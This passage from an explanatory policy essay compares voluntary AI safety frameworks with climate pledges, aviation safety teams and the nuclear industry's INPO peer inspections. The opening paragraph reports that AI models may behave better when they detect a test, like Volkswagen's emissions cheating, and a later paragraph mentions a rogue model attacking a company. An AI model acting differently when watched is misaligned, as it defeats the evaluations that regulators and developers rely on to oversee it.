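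Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI knows when it is being tested*, compares such models to the Volkswagen diesels that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. In both cases, a regulator who relies on a test can end up rewarding good behaviour that occurs only during the test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. AI companies can likewise monitor models after release, which should reveal frequent misbehaviour but may come too late if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

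### Harm that comes all at once

Every tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage, so a steelmaker that cuts more than it promised can make up for one that cuts less, but a careful AI developer can't offset a catastrophe that a careless one causes.

This problem remains even if every developer means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the most mistaken of them decides the outcome. If each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one making this mistake would be 23% with five developers and 46% with twelve. An industry-wide average, which was a sensible target for emissions, would be a poor measure of this risk.

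Rare harm also makes a framework harder to evaluate. Keidanren had a new emissions figure every year, but an AI framework can look successful for a decade because nothing terrible happened. If a group of careless companies faced a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful group faced 1%, the careless group would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, compared with 90% for the careful group. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that a group was careful.

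Smaller incidents help to fill the gap. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its security and California a reason to sue. But near misses are useful only if companies report them, whereas a federation did not need its members' reports to know that carbon dioxide existed.

### Decisions every few weeks

A Japanese industry federation that set a target in 1997 for 2010 had more than a decade to revise it, and outsiders had to wait just as long to learn whether it was met. An AI company has to apply its framework whenever it releases an important model, so outsiders can observe many decisions over the same length of time, and companies can correct a bad rule sooner.

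Frequent releases help people learn whether frameworks work, but they also leave less time for each test and make each decision less thorough. If a company released a model every six weeks and completed a full risk report every six months, about four models would reach customers between reports. Companies may also change their rules before anyone has seen them work. Anthropic, for example, has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI research.

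### Who pays, and who stays out

Even an undemanding climate plan could do some good by prompting a firm to notice energy savings that would pay for themselves. Some AI safety work also benefits the developer, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions and reports honestly on what it has done. But few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that customer demand also gives developers too little reason to prevent a rogue model from attacking an unrelated company, because neither the developer nor the user suffers directly.

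Lawsuits don't fully correct this, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removes the risk for less than that. If the developer is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is at most $100 million, and a purely profit-minded developer would spend no more than that. Trout adds that many AI companies are start-ups losing money quickly, and that their managers are likely to fear falling behind more than a remote disaster. Safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it.

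Competition has already changed what companies promise, most clearly when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company weakens its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. The evidence about what companies do is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in the second half of 2026 without waiting for competitors to match them. Those delays lasted only weeks, so they show that a leading company will accept a short delay, but not that it would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

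Companies that sign nothing create another problem. Böhringer and Frondel warned that the firms most likely to join a voluntary climate plan already have high standards, and that their good record can protect other firms from regulation. Those firms do at least cut emissions, whereas the frameworks of careful AI companies might reassure legislators even though the main danger comes from companies without one.

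*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a theoretical study, gives more reason for hope. It models a race in which each developer can choose safety or speed. Punishing every risk-taker produces bad results in some versions of the race, because some risks are worth taking. Letting developers commit to acting safely, and punishing only those who break that commitment, produces good results in all the short races studied.

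In the model, developers can sign only a promise to act safely. Real AI companies write their own frameworks, which makes their situation closer to the Singapore experiment, where players wrote their own pledges and penalties had no effect.

### Comparisons with greenwashing

Writers who compare AI safety promises with climate promises have mostly been thinking of advertising, not industry-wide emission plans. The forum post *Beware safety washing* starts from greenwashing, in which companies mislead people into thinking their products or practices are good for the environment. An AI company could do something similar by publicising a safety team while giving it little power. The post predicts that such claims would make terms lose their meaning and lead people who care about AI safety to work on the wrong things.

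One reader replied that the post was too mild. The reader argued that safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had placated people worried about human extinction, and that these people should instead push for a moratorium on building more powerful AI. The first claim fits survey experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in which voluntary programmes weakened even activists' support for stricter rules.

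But the accusation of greenwashing is too narrow for the climate plans, and probably for the AI frameworks. Greenwashing means misleading people, so the term doesn't cover an industry that honestly reports meeting an easy target.

### Lessons from aviation

Climate may also be the wrong comparison for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill people and industry bodies have been central to improving safety. They argue that similar bodies could use AI companies' expertise and resources to reduce risk without overburdening the companies. They draw four lessons from each industry and make recommendations to national regulators and AI consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum.

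American aviation is an encouraging example. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Stellar CAST* (2007). The White House set up a commission, and in 1997 government and industry created the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find and adopt the most useful safety improvements. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008.

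NHTSA credits the fall in risk to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so, as with the climate plans, some of it might have happened without the voluntary effort. If those other changes alone would have halved the risk, that would still leave a further fall of about two thirds, far more than any climate plan achieved. Some improvement was also likely anyway after such a bad run of accidents.

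Aviation had two advantages that AI lacks. Crashes were public and frequent enough to study, and the victims were the airlines' own customers, who could choose not to fly. The government also belonged to the safety team from the start, so the team's work was never self-regulation in the way that Keidanren's plan was.

### How American nuclear companies police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission said that meeting the government's rules was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". That year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They reasoned that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

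INPO has no legal authority, but it inspects every plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that it inspected each one about every 17 months. The inspection teams include staff from other nuclear companies, who know where a plant's weaknesses are likely to be. In 2006 the industry lent more than 600 people for short assignments, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). After an inspection, INPO gives the plant a numerical rating and discusses the results with the company's chief executive. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of these executives and to reviews that are very critical but private.

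If a company ignores the findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it hard for a company to get insurance, because the industry's jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership. The insurer also reads the inspection reports, which now influence its premiums. Nuclear companies have another reason to watch one another because, as the commentator Reddy explains, federal law requires each to contribute to the compensation if another has a major accident.

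Peer pressure works better when the peers can call on someone with legal power. INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own inspectors at the plants and can revoke a licence. Trout, citing Joseph Rees's history of the industry, describes a case in which INPO forced out two top executives of a nuclear company by passing damaging information to the NRC.

The record since then is good. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. These figures come from INPO itself. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so INPO can't be responsible for all of the improvement.

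Much of this safety work also paid for itself by raising output. A reactor running at 91% of capacity sells 44% more electricity than the same reactor at 63%. An INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In this respect, nuclear safety is more like saving energy than withholding a profitable AI model. INPO's success is therefore better evidence that voluntary frameworks can prevent malfunctions, which customers also want, than that they can prevent misuse.

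### Which of these conditions does AI have?

| US nuclear power | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every company that runs a plant belongs to INPO | No body includes every leading developer |
| Experts from other companies inspect each plant | Outside evaluators visit some developers, mostly by invitation |
| Insurance depends on membership | No equivalent |
| Companies help pay for one another's accidents | No equivalent |
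| A regulator can close a plant | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model; the US has no clear equivalent |

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear that an accident at one company could harm them all. Trout thinks an AI version of Three Mile Island could do this, and he sees the Frontier Model Forum as the beginnings of an INPO, though with "a very long way to go". The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning might become a stronger candidate. But AI companies compete for customers, so one developer can benefit from another's embarrassment, whereas American electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions and seldom competed.

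Insurance is the largest gap. According to Trout, the AI insurance policies sold in 2025 covered small and medium accidents. He proposes that governments require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. A developer that had to pay for its rivals' disasters would have good reason to inspect those rivals. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. AI Frontiers also trusts insurers more than auditors chosen by developers, because an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk.

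This plan has two problems. Nuclear companies already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout takes this as a sign that a jointly owned insurer works better than an ordinary one, but a single accident is weak evidence. An insurer owned by a few developers also couldn't cover the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic has warned investors about, although it could still charge a careless member higher premiums.

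*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who draw on nuclear power for domestic AI safety rules are generally optimistic. The nuclear case is a better guide than climate plans to building an institution that changes companies' behaviour. But most AI frameworks are still promises that companies write for themselves, and climate plans are the better guide to judging those.

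INPO also has weaknesses that AI companies could easily copy. In 2002, after more than twenty years of peer inspections, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have serious damage to its reactor vessel lid. INPO blamed the damage partly on a poor safety culture. INPO also keeps its reports secret. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank with one another, but it leaves the public dependent on the regulator.

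New companies are entering the industry, and it is unclear whether the system can survive without the conditions that created it. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Many of the nine are start-ups that were founded after the Three Mile Island accident and have never built a reactor. One of them, Oklo, hopes to join and is backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair defends the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture.
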